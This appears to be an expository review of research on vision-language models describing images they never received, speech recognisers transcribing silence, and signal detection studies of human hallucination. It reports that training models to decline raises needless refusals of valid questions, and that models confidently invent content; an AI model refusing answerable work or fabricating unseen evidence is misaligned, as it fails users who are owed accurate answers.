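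The replies were detailed and often contradicted each other. Asked which tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with supporting anatomical detail. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342.

Small changes in wording had large effects. An instruction to rely on the visual evidence, which is common in evaluations, pushed most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. Stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. It did so even in the companies' own chat products, which otherwise flagged the missing image more often than the same models did through the programming interface. A mirage rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

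*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of unwarranted answers for 14 models, some of them newer. Its 19,004 question–image pairs were divided equally among four types: the right image, a wrong image of the right kind, an unrelated image and a black image. The rates are shares of all pairs, so they cannot exceed 75%, because a quarter of the pairs are valid. The table converts some of them into shares of the invalid pairs.

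| Model | Question alone | With a request to classify the image too |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 13% |
| LLaVA-OV-Qwen2-7B | 100% | 44% |

For the right-hand column, the prompt also asked the model to label the image as related, unrelated or blank. The large drop suggests that the better models can often detect a mismatch but don't report it unless asked. If so, much of the left-hand column reflects how the models answer rather than a failure to read the image.

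The rates in the left-hand column are probably too high as well. The judge checked only for signs of uncertainty, so a reply that accurately described the wrong image would still count against the model. Ahmed and colleagues compared a judge of this kind with human annotators. For the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the judge flagged 74% of replies as mirages, a judge that also received a caption of the image flagged 45%, and the annotators flagged 39%. The judges and annotators agreed well on blank images, so the no-image rates in *Mirage* are likely to be more reliable.

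### Benchmarks that models can pass without looking

Asadi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models (2.5 Pro and 3 Pro) on six standard visual benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. On MicroVQA, a multiple-choice test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% of questions right with the images and 44% without. Random guessing among five options would get 20%.

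In a more extreme test, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it beat every frontier model they tried and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Many of the answers are evidently predictable from the wording of the questions.

The 70–80% figure overstates the problem, though, because it doesn't account for lucky guesses. A coin toss gets 50% right on a yes/no benchmark, which is 71% of the score of a model that gets 70% right. To try to separate luck from the problem itself, Ahmed and colleagues gave 4,751 questions without their images to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. At least one of the five models was right on 46% of the questions. On the multiple-choice and yes/no questions, five random guessers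 would have done better than the models by that measure. On the remaining open-ended questions, where a blind guess rarely succeeds, at least one model was right 17.5% of the time.

Benchmarks also differ in how much the image matters. In the same study, average accuracy on questions about scanned documents rose from 12% to 89% when the models received the image. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert medical questions, it rose only from 41% to 43%, although a limit on answer length may have lowered some scores.

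Asadi and colleagues suggest cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the models being compared answers correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA then fell to 15.4%, below chance. A score that low suggests that the filter removes questions whose wording gives away the answer and keeps those whose wording points to a wrong one. The cleaned scores can rank the models used in the cleaning, as Asadi and colleagues intend, but they don't measure how well any of them reads images.

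They also found that GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks when they told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess. They infer that the model works differently when it proceeds as if an image were there. This is possible, but they also asked the model to give a reason for its answer, so the prompts differed in more than one way.

### Why a description of a missing image is gap-filling

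When a model describes an image it never received, it uses the question and whatever its parameters store to fill in the specific content an image would have provided. The description is therefore a gap-filling error, not a misreading. If the reply opens with "Based on the image provided", it is also a source error, because it wrongly attributes that content to an image.

Results from the other conditions are harder to interpret. A model that describes lungs in a black rectangle has made a perceptual error in the functional sense, because it did receive an input and got it wrong. But if it gives the same description with no image, it probably didn't misread the rectangle. When the model is given another patient's X-ray, a wrong answer could come from misreading that X-ray or from ignoring it, and comparing the answer with the no-image one helps to tell which.

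Correct answers can be ungrounded too. Suppose 80% of the X-rays in a test show no fracture. A model that always answers "no fracture" is right about 80% of them without using the images, and its written reasoning may describe smooth, intact bone each time. Neither the score nor the reasoning would show that the model ignores the X-rays, but replacing them would, because its answers would stay the same.

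In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that models produce some such answers directly from patterns in the text, while others involve a false image-like representation inside the model. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate replies that barely changed without the image from replies that depended on it. On radiology questions, a simple probe was right 72–75% of the time in two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. This shows that internal activity differs between the two kinds of reply, but not that the models form a false internal picture.

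*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested whether models can report that they need a missing input, using GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open-weight models. Each model received one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster, and predicted the answer it would give with both. The experimenters then supplied the missing input. For film genres, the answer changed in 70% of cases in the median setting, while the models predicted a change in fewer than 10%.

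The size of that gap depends partly on the method. Adding or dropping one genre from a list counted as a change, and the prompt told models that repeating their answer was expected if the missing input would add nothing. Without that statement, two of the models predicted changes in a median of 32% of film cases, up from 10%. Even so, a model's claim that it has enough information is poor evidence that it does. Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and never changed in the other two.

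### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. Training minimises a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. They prove that the best model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best model that uses it by exactly

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

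where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The difference, I, is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the wording nearly settles the answer, I is close to zero and training barely penalises a model for ignoring the picture. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never receives a penalty for answering when it should decline.

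Their remedy is to first train the module that connects the image encoder to the language model, so that a question matches its own image better than other images. They then train the language model on four versions of each question. One has the right image and the right answer. The other three use a blank image, a wrong image of the right kind and an unrelated image, each with a refusal as the answer.

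They applied this to ten open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 12 billion parameters, in 15 training runs. The models answered as if the image were valid in 45–88% of the invalid cases before training and in 3–18% afterwards. The averages for four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B show where the improvement came from.

| Image sent | Error counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Unwarranted answer | 73.9% | 0.4% |
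| Unrelated | Unwarranted answer | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the right kind | Unwarranted answer | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Needless refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The method almost eliminated the easy failures but left most of the hard ones. When given another patient's X-ray, the model still gave an unwarranted answer about a quarter of the time. This is also the mix-up a busy hospital is most likely to miss.

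The four Qwen runs, which differed only in their random seed, needlessly refused between 3.5% and 25% of questions for which they had the right image. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44% of such questions, and its accuracy fell from 53% to 36%. The Qwen runs with the fewest unwarranted answers had the most needless refusals. When Ahmed and colleagues adjusted two of these runs to refuse equally often, the runs' rates of unwarranted answers differed by at most 2.7 percentage points, down from 8.1. So those two runs differed mainly in how readily they answered, and hardly at all in how well they detected a bad image.

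The training did more than make Qwen generally cautious, since its accuracy with the right image stayed close to the original 47%. Instructing the untrained model to abstain cut unwarranted answers to 7%, but it then refused 38% of the valid questions. Training it instead to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the rate of unwarranted answers at 77%. The model apparently had to be trained on the same question with both good and bad images to learn to use the image when deciding whether to answer.

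### What speech recognisers write when nobody speaks

For a speech recogniser, a recording without speech is the equivalent of a blank image. The recogniser still receives an input, and the correct transcript is empty, so any words it outputs are an error about that input.

The 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which made the problem widely known, used recordings of people talking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) recounts that they ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection for research on the language disorder aphasia, through OpenAI's Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common in transcripts of speakers who paused for longer.

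The rates are far higher when the audio contains no speech. Zolkepli gave Whisper large-v3 three kinds of speechless audio, and it wrote words for 62% of 42 clips of room tone, 97% of 600 music clips and 90% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. When any output was counted, even a lone full stop, the rate was 100% for all three. The room-tone figure is rough because the 42 clips combine only six background noises with seven durations.

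Those tests ran without Whisper's built-in filter, which discards a transcript if the model gives a high enough probability that nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) left the filter on. Large-v3 still produced text for 44% of clips from one collection of environmental sounds, 76% from a collection of city sounds and 21% from FSD50K, the collection that also supplied Zolkepli's 1,168 clips. The filter may explain most of the difference between 90% and 21%, but the two studies selected different clips. The 21% figure is also the same, to two decimal places, as the one for the much smaller Whisper small model, so it could be a copying error.

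Other recognisers make the same mistake. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that, on a set of noise recordings, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25% of files and Funasr-ASR for 29%.

Whisper's training data are a likely explanation. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, and *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) notes that stretches of silence or music may have been paired with arbitrary text. Zolkepli gives "thank you for watching" over background music as an example of the result. Tests can easily miss the problem because most speech collections include only the parts of recordings where someone is talking. Zolkepli searched two collections containing much YouTube material and found invented or endlessly repeated text in 0.4% of clips from the collection cut to speech and 55% of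 clips from the uncut collection.

Training a speech recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech, a drawback similar to that of teaching a vision-language model to decline. A Malay version of Whisper trained partly on non-speech audio wrote words for only 17% of the room-tone clips, but it recovered just 41% of phrases that were really spoken, compared with 70% for large-v3. Zolkepli got better results by training on both speechless audio with empty transcripts and recordings of a synthetic voice saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words for 2% of the room-tone clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, though it still wrote words for 48% of a harder set of real voice-free recordings.

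### What people report from noise

In the White Christmas test, an experimenter plays a song, then plays white noise and suggests that the song may be hidden in it. The noise does not contain the song, and the experimenter counts how often the listener reports hearing it. *Psychosis proneness, loneliness, and hallucinations in nonclinical individuals* describes a version with *Somewhere Over the Rainbow* and about three minutes of noise. Listeners were told that the song might be present below the threshold of hearing, and to press a key if "you think or believe that you hear the song clearly".

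A listener who presses the key in this test may have vividly experienced the song, or may have mistaken a memory of the song just played for sound, which would be a source error. But listeners are also told they can press if they merely believe the song is there, and that several presses are fine. Someone who hears only hiss may therefore press to be helpful or to avoid seeming inattentive. The instructions also contradict themselves, since a song below the threshold of hearing can't be heard clearly. Like the statement that a message has one attachment, they suggest that something is present, except that a person may comply without having heard anything. The number of presses is therefore a poor estimate of how many people hallucinate.

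Some experimenters reduce the problem by including real speech. *White noise speech illusions in the general population* describes a task with 75 sound fragments in random order: 25 of pure noise, 25 with barely audible speech and 25 with clear speech. After each fragment, participants choose between positive speech, negative speech, neutral speech, no speech and a fifth option. In the version that *Can an experimental white noise task assess psychosis vulnerability* describes, the fifth option is "uncertain", so people who are unsure don't have to guess that they heard a voice. Experimenters can use the clear fragments to check whether someone is doing the task, and the instructions don't have to mislead anyone. But the real speech still leads participants to expect speech, which is partly why the experimenters included it.

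Visual tests show the size of the effect more clearly. Partos, Cropper and Rawlings (2016), in *You Don't See What I See*, showed 102 psychology students 60 random dot patterns and told them, falsely, that some contained something meaningful. On average, the students reported a face, figure, scene or other complex image in 11.4% of the patterns. They also viewed 180 images of cloud-like noise, half of which contained a faint photograph or cartoon, and the rate of complex false reports was 9.0%. That rate includes both images reported in noise alone and gross misreadings of real pictures, such as a dragon fighting a dinosaur in a photograph of leaves.

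To measure suggestibility, the experimenters read the students a short story and asked leading questions about it. They then told every student, truthfully or not, that some answers were wrong, and asked again. Students who changed more answers under this pressure also tended to report more complex images in the random dots, after adjusting for their other scores. For the cloud-like noise, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. Partos and colleagues take this as a sign that the cloud-like noise task is free of suggestion. But with about 100 students, a modest effect could easily go undetected, and they don't report testing whether the two links differ.

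All of these tests still present a stimulus. White noise is a sound and random dots are a pattern, so a song or a face that someone finds in them is closer to pareidolia than to a hallucination. Sensory deprivation, in which a person spends time with minimal light and sound, is closer to the no-image condition, and de Boer and colleagues list it among the causes of hallucinations in people. But it doesn't remove suggestion, because someone who agrees to sit in a dark, silent room and describe any unusual experiences already knows what the experimenter hopes to hear about.

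The effect of suggestion is easier to measure when the experimenter varies the suggestion and keeps the stimuli the same. In a second experiment, Partos and colleagues told three groups, 95 other students in all, to expect faces in 25%, 50% or 75% of a series of noisy images, but every group received faces in half of them. Across all groups, the students reported a face in 23% of the images without one and 63% of the images with one. The false-report rate was well above the 9% in the first experiment, but the task had also changed. The students pressed one of two keys after a one-second glimpse instead of describing what they saw.

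Students who scored high on a questionnaire about unusual experiences reported more faces that were not there. They were both readier to report a face and worse at telling faces from noise. The experimenters could work this out only because half of the images contained a face. Partos and colleagues conclude that differences in openness to instruction do not explain the extra false reports.

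## Separating what is perceived from the tendency to answer yes

People may report a face that isn't there because they are inclined to say yes or because they have trouble telling faces from noise. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure these two causes separately.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Suppose a listener hears many short bursts of noise, half of which contain a faint voice, and answers yes or no after each to whether there was a voice. The hit rate H is the share of bursts with a voice that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of noise-only bursts that get a yes.

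The theory assumes that every burst produces some internal evidence for a voice. The amount varies even between identical bursts, because ears and brains add their own noise. In the simplest version, the amounts on noise-only trials follow a bell curve, and the amounts on voice trials follow one of the same width with a higher mean. The listener answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

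Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between the centres. A negative c means that the listener is ready to say yes, and a positive c means that the listener is cautious. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the usual formulas:

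d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z, so researchers often add half a trial to each count before calculating.

Here are three invented listeners.

| Listener | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
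| Ben | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| Carla | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0 |

For Ana, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25. Her d′ is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09, and her c is −½(0.84 − 0.25) = −0.29.

Ana and Ben are equally good at telling voices from noise, but Ana needs less evidence to say she heard a voice. She therefore catches voices that Ben misses, but also makes twice as many false alarms, reporting voices that are not there. Carla makes as many false alarms as Ana because voices and plain noise sound much alike to her. Ana could halve her false alarms by becoming as strict as Ben and still catch 60% of the voices, whereas Carla would catch only 37% if she halved hers. A test that plays only noise, such as the White Christmas test, would give Ana and Carla the same score.

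The two measures are not fully independent, because a loss of sensitivity can change c even if the threshold stays in the same place relative to the noise. Ana's and Carla's thresholds are equally far above the centre of the noise curve, so their false-alarm rates match. Their values of c differ only because Carla's voice curve is closer to the noise curve.

### What voice-in-noise tests show about people who hallucinate

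*Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies* (Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus, 2026) pooled 15 studies of this kind with 1,391 participants. The tests averaged 67 trials, slightly more than half of which contained a voice. Five studies compared patients who hallucinate with patients who do not, so illness in general is unlikely to explain the difference. The other ten compared people from the general population who scored high or low on questionnaires such as the Launay–Slade scale.

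The table gives the results as Hedges' g, the difference between groups in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative values mean that people who hallucinate, or are prone to it, were more inclined to say yes (middle column) or less sensitive (right-hand column).

| Sample | Response bias | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | −0.88 (−1.58 to −0.17) | +0.37 (0.00 to 0.75) |
| General population | −0.43 (−0.74 to −0.11) | −0.17 (−0.28 to −0.07) |

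Hallucination is therefore associated mainly with a pattern like Ana's. In the general population, it is also associated with a small loss of sensitivity. Among patients, the estimate points the other way, suggesting that those who hallucinate are slightly better at telling voices from noise, but it comes from only 210 patients across five studies and its interval touches zero.

The overall difference in bias, −0.56, is fairly robust. When Medcalf-Bell and colleagues removed two outlying studies and the group comparisons with 20 or fewer hallucinating participants, the difference shrank to −0.39 and the remaining studies agreed closely. But results across the full set of studies varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a difference anywhere between −1.40 and +0.27. Some of this variation may arise because no two of the clinical studies used the same method to decide who hallucinates.

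In an earlier meta-analysis, Brookwell, Bentall and Varese (2013) also linked hallucination to readiness to say yes, and found a larger effect. Medcalf-Bell and colleagues attribute the decrease to the larger samples in recent studies. The two reviews also differ in scope, because the 2013 one combined signal detection with tasks in which people recall whether they or someone else produced a word. Brookwell and colleagues interpreted all these results as signs of one "externalizing bias", a tendency to attribute one's own mental events to the outside world. In *The effect of auditory verbal imagery on signal detection in hallucination-prone individuals*, Moseley, Smailes and colleagues (2016) quote figures for this bias from a meta-analysis, which were 0.50 with neutral words, 0.62 with unpleasant words and 0.75 with pleasant ones. Only five studies contributed to that comparison, too few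 to show that emotional tone matters.

Results differ in other illnesses. In *Compensatory shifts in visual perception are associated with hallucinations*, Bowman, Bruce and colleagues (2017) tested people with Lewy body disorders, a group that includes Parkinson's disease and a related dementia. They showed each person 40 ambiguous images, half of which hid a degraded picture of, for example, a teapot. Without a related picture shown first as a hint, the average d′ was 0.46 in the 16 patients with visual hallucinations and 2.33 in the 19 without. The patients with hallucinations resemble Carla much more than Ana. They also had worse eyesight and lower cognitive scores, either of which could reduce sensitivity.

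Bowman and colleagues conclude that such patients accept illusory objects to avoid missing real ones, which is a claim about the criterion, but their figures don't establish it. For images without a hint, they report a c of +0.28 for the hallucinating group, which would mean caution about answering yes. Yet the group's average hit and false-alarm rates (53% and 63%) imply a negative c and even a d′ below zero. Averages of individual c and d′ values can differ from values computed from average rates, but a mismatch this large makes the exact figures hard to trust. The difference in sensitivity between the groups is large enough to remain despite this problem.

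### Why a shift in c may come from perception

In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues (2015) argue that it is a mistake to treat d′ as a measure of perception and c as a measure of how people answer, because a real change in perception may change c, the measured bias.

The Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, makes a line with outward-pointing fins at its ends look longer than it is. If someone has to say whether lines are long or short, adding these fins to every line makes them answer "long" more often for both long and short lines. They can still tell the two apart as well as before, so d′ stays the same, but c falls even though only the lines' appearance has changed.

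The algebra shows why more answers of the same kind can't settle the matter. Put the centre of the noise curve at 0, the centre of the voice curve at d and the threshold at t. Now suppose that some change in perception adds an amount k to the evidence on every trial, with or without a voice. Then

z(F) = k − t and z(H) = d + k − t,

so d′ = d and c = t − k − d/2.

The formulas depend only on the difference between t and k. Ben would therefore have the same hits and false alarms as Ana if he lowered his threshold by 0.59, or if every burst sounded more like speech to him by the same amount.

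Mental imagery is one candidate for k. Moseley and colleagues asked people to imagine saying a short sentence, such as "I am happy", while they listened for a voice speaking that sentence in noise. People prone to hallucinations were more inclined to report the voice when they used imagery. If they mistook some of their inner speech for sound, the shift in c reflects a source error rather than a change in hearing or a habit of saying yes.

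Brain recordings can suggest where a bias toward one answer arises, though the evidence so far is indirect. In *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination*, Tarasi, Alamia and Romei (2025) had 42 people judge whether faint moving dots drifted left or right. Participants whose brain waves, estimated from scalp electrodes, travelled more strongly from the left motion area to the right one favoured "left" (c = −0.16). The others slightly favoured "right" (c = +0.04), and sensitivity was about the same in both groups. Tarasi and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the sensory representation of motion, because they found the imbalance in visual areas and not further forward in the brain. This is plausible, but a correlation across 42 people can't show that the waves caused the answers.

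### Experiments that try to separate perceiving from answering

To separate k from t, an experimenter needs a second condition in which one of them is known to stay fixed. *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts* describes one way to do this with animals, which can't explain their choices. The experimenter mixes different kinds of stimuli at random and sets the rewards so that the animal gains no extra reward by using a different threshold for each kind. If the animal's bias still differs between kinds, the difference probably comes from perception.

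**Payoffs and reproduction.** Another approach changes the rewards and asks for something other than yes or no. If missing a faint light is penalized more heavily, people report it more often, but it isn't obvious whether they see it more often. In a survey of consciousness researchers, two in three thought people would not see it more often, and one in four thought they definitely would. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues, 2026) tested this by flashing a faint striped patch, or nothing, for a fortieth of a second. On half the trials, participants reported whether a patch was present. On the other half, they turned a mouse wheel until a second patch matched the contrast of what they had seen.

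In one condition, people lost five points for a miss and one for a false alarm. In another, 90% of trials contained a patch. In a third, a small dot drew attention to where a patch might appear. All three made people report a patch more often. They also mostly raised the average contrast people set, as if the patches looked stronger. But that average combines how often people set the contrast to zero, meaning they saw nothing, with how strong they made the patch otherwise. Using a model that separates the two, Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found that payoffs and base rates changed the share of zeros, while the attention cue changed the strength of the visible patches. In a later experiment without yes/no questions, payoffs and base rates no longer affected the settings.

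The results suggest that expecting a signal can change what people report without changing how the signal looks, at least for faint stripes. This conclusion assumes that a change in what people see would alter the average strength of visible patches. If expectation occasionally made people see a full-strength patch where they would otherwise have seen nothing, the share of zeros would change, but that average might not.

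Experimenters can also ask what the person perceived. Nartker and colleagues did this with inattentional blindness, in which people who are busy with one task fail to report something else in plain view. Participants compared the arms of a cross, and on the last trial an unexpected red line appeared to one side. Afterwards, 28.6% said that they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked to guess the side, 63.6% of these people chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so as a group they had perceived more than they reported. In later experiments, some participants were shown no extra line, which provided a false-alarm rate and showed that people were cautious about reporting one (c = 0.31 in one experiment and 0.45 in another).

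Pokorny, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content*, used follow-up questions to check whether participants were reporting faces they hadn't seen. More than 800 adolescents and young adults, many at high risk of psychosis, looked at Mooney faces, stark black-and-white images in which patches of light and shadow form a face. Whenever participants reported a face, they also had to say whether it was a man or a woman and an adult or a child. Someone who answers "yes" without seeing a face should do badly on these questions.

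Participants who reported more faces in the upside-down images tended to have more severe psychotic symptoms, though the correlation was modest (0.19). The correlation remained significant after adjusting for how often participants got age and gender right. Those who reported more faces also tended to report more speech in distorted recordings (correlation about 0.33). Pokorny and colleagues take these results as evidence that the reports reflect perception. The correlation between the two tasks only weakly supports this, because a general habit of answering yes would also produce it.

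A bigger problem is that every image contained a face and every recording contained speech. Every yes answer was therefore a hit, so neither d′ nor c can be calculated, and the people at risk may simply have been better at finding faces. Pokorny and colleagues reply that d′ would be a poor guide anyway, because a person with strong expectations may actually see a face where there is none, and the formula would count this as an error. That is a fair point about how to interpret d′, but the study still needed images without faces. Follow-up questions would be of limited use for those images, because there would be no correct age or gender to compare the answers with.

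Experimenters can ask for confidence ratings whether or not a signal is present. A listener who answers "yes" to be helpful should be unsure, while one who seemed to hear a voice should be fairly certain. Maniscalco and Lau, in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, describe meta-d′, which measures how closely confidence follows accuracy and is meant to be free of response bias. However, people also have a threshold for reporting confidence, so someone who says "yes" on little evidence may say "certain" on little evidence too.

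In *Striatal dopamine mediates hallucination-like perception in mice*, Schmack and colleagues (2021) measured a mouse's confidence by how long it would wait for a reward. Mice listened for a tone in noise and chose one port if they heard it and another if they did not. Rewards for correct choices came after an unpredictable delay, so a mouse that was unsure did better to give up early and start a new trial than to keep waiting. The researchers defined a hallucination-like percept as a false alarm followed by a long wait.

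These confident false alarms became more common when the mice had reason to expect tones and when they received ketamine, a drug that can cause hallucinations in people. Dopamine levels in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, rose before the false alarms. Stimulating the dopamine neurons that project there made the false alarms more frequent, and haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug, reversed the increase. In a similar task for people, those who made confident false alarms more often also reported more hallucinations on a questionnaire.

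The dopamine results are strong evidence about cause because the experimenters controlled the neurons directly. It is less certain whether the mice heard a tone. An animal that has learned to expect tones has good reason to choose the tone port and to wait longer, even if the noise sounds no different to it.

**Conditioned hallucinations.** In *Pavlovian conditioning–induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors* (2017), Powers, Mathys and Corlett trained people to expect a tone when they saw a checkerboard. They repeatedly presented the checkerboard with a faint tone, then made the tone fainter and often left it out. Participants pressed a button to say whether they had heard the tone, and held the button down longer if they were more confident. A conditioned hallucination was a report of a tone when only the checkerboard was present.

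The participants included people with and without a psychotic illness, and in each group some heard voices and some did not. Most of the voice-hearers without an illness described themselves as psychics. Whether or not they were ill, people who heard voices were more likely to report hearing tones that had not been played, and they were more confident in those reports. According to a computational model of their answers, they gave more weight to what they had learned to expect than to what reached their ears. Brain scans taken during these reports showed activity in parts of the auditory cortex that also responded to real tones.

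Kafadar and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with 249 people who hallucinated and 209 who did not. The rate of conditioned hallucinations correlated more closely with how often people had hallucinated recently than with how often they had at their worst. In 40 participants who took the task again later, the rate rose or fell with their symptoms. Benrimoh and colleagues (2024) replaced the tones with speech and tested 88 people online. People prone to hallucinate again had more conditioned hallucinations but, contrary to the earlier results, they were also less sensitive to the real speech and less confident in their answers.

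The link with hallucination looks solid, but how to interpret it remains open. The checkerboard leads participants to expect a tone, much as a high base rate does, and Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues found that base rates changed reports without changing appearance. The activity in auditory cortex is the best evidence that something sensory also happens, but it is not conclusive, because imagining a sound can activate auditory areas too.

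### Yes-bias in vision-language models

The same ambiguity arises when a vision-language model reports an object that is not in the image. In 2023, Li, Du and colleagues introduced a widely used test for this called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). Models answer questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", half of them about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. Several models of the time, including LLaVA, answered yes to almost every question.

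Some common scores hide a tendency to answer yes. On a balanced test, a model that always answers yes gets 50% right, the same as a coin toss. But its F1 score is 67%, compared with 50% for a coin toss, because F1 combines the share of present objects the model finds (all of them) with the share of its yes answers that are correct (half). POPE also reports the share of yes answers, which reveals the tendency. Calculating d′ would reveal it too, because the model's hit and false-alarm rates are equal, which gives a d′ of zero.

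POPE chooses absent objects in three ways: at random, from the objects most common in the image collection, or from those that often appear with what the image shows. A habit of saying yes would cause false alarms equally often in all three cases. A model whose false alarms are mainly about objects that often appear with those shown, such as a fork when there is only a plate, is probably relying on what it has learned about typical scenes.

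Accuracy can still rank models misleadingly in more recent tests. In *GeoContext* (2026), Zhang and Wang asked five vision-language models whether a street photograph was taken within 150 metres of a claimed place. None reached a d′ of 1, so all five were less sensitive than Ana and Ben. The models differed greatly in how readily they accepted a claim, and ranking them by accuracy therefore reversed their order by sensitivity. For example, if only 20 of 100 claims are true, a model that rejects everything is 80% accurate with a d′ of zero, while a model that accepts 80% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones is 72% accurate with a d′ of about 1.4.

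The models stated a confidence of at least 0.8 in 84% of the cases where they accepted a false claim. High stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that a model found support for its answer in the image. A mouse's waiting time is more informative, because the mouse gives up time to wait, whereas a model can state a high number without sacrificing anything.

A preference for the word "yes" or "no" can also look like a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separate this preference from a threshold by reversing the question. They asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a particular tool in a particular situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored how much the tool would help, from −3 to +3, and the criterion was the score at which a model said yes half the time. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well,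 18 were biased against saying yes.

They then asked 16 models the opposite question, for example whether using the tool was a mistake. If τ is the model's real threshold for accepting the tool and b is its preference for the word "No", the original question gives a criterion of τ + b and the reversed question gives τ − b. The average of the two is the threshold, and half their difference is the preference. For three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, the preference was 3 to 4 points and the threshold was within a point of zero, so their apparent reluctance to use tools came mostly from the preference for "No". The other 12 models remained reluctant after this correction.

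A tester could do the same with images by asking both "Is there a dog in the picture?" and "Is the picture free of dogs?" This works only if the model processes the negative question correctly, and some models don't.

### When the answer does not match what the model represents

Whether the evidence or the threshold changed is the hardest question to answer about people. It is easier to investigate in a model, because researchers can inspect and replace the model's internal states. In *Represented but misread* (2026), Laubrock did this for judgements about text. He asked six open-weight models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. The models were two sizes of Gemma 3, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. He tested each as a base model, which has only been pretrained, and again after post-training.

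Many of the models gave nearly every text the same answer, which makes hit and false-alarm rates almost useless. Laubrock therefore compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the words for "AI" and "human". He used these to calculate the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a more AI-leaning score than a randomly chosen human text, and converted it with the formula d′ = √2 × z(AUC). An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of zero, and a lower AUC gives a negative d′, which means that the model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Moving the threshold would not affect this d′, because it does not change the ranking.

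Probes of the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well. Their median d′ was 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' own answers was often close to zero or negative. After post-training, Qwen3 8B's answers had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments. Across the six models, post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average, but the effect varied considerably with the model, the type of text and the wording of the question.

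A pilot test with larger models shows the difference between sensitivity and bias most clearly. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the chat messages and rated their confidence. None of them identified more than 16% of the AI messages under any prompt. But Claude Opus 4.6's ratings gave an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, so it could partly tell the messages apart and had a very strong bias against answering "AI". GPT-5.4-mini's AUC was between 0.20 and 0.34, which is worse than chance (0.5), so a lower threshold for answering "AI" would not have helped.

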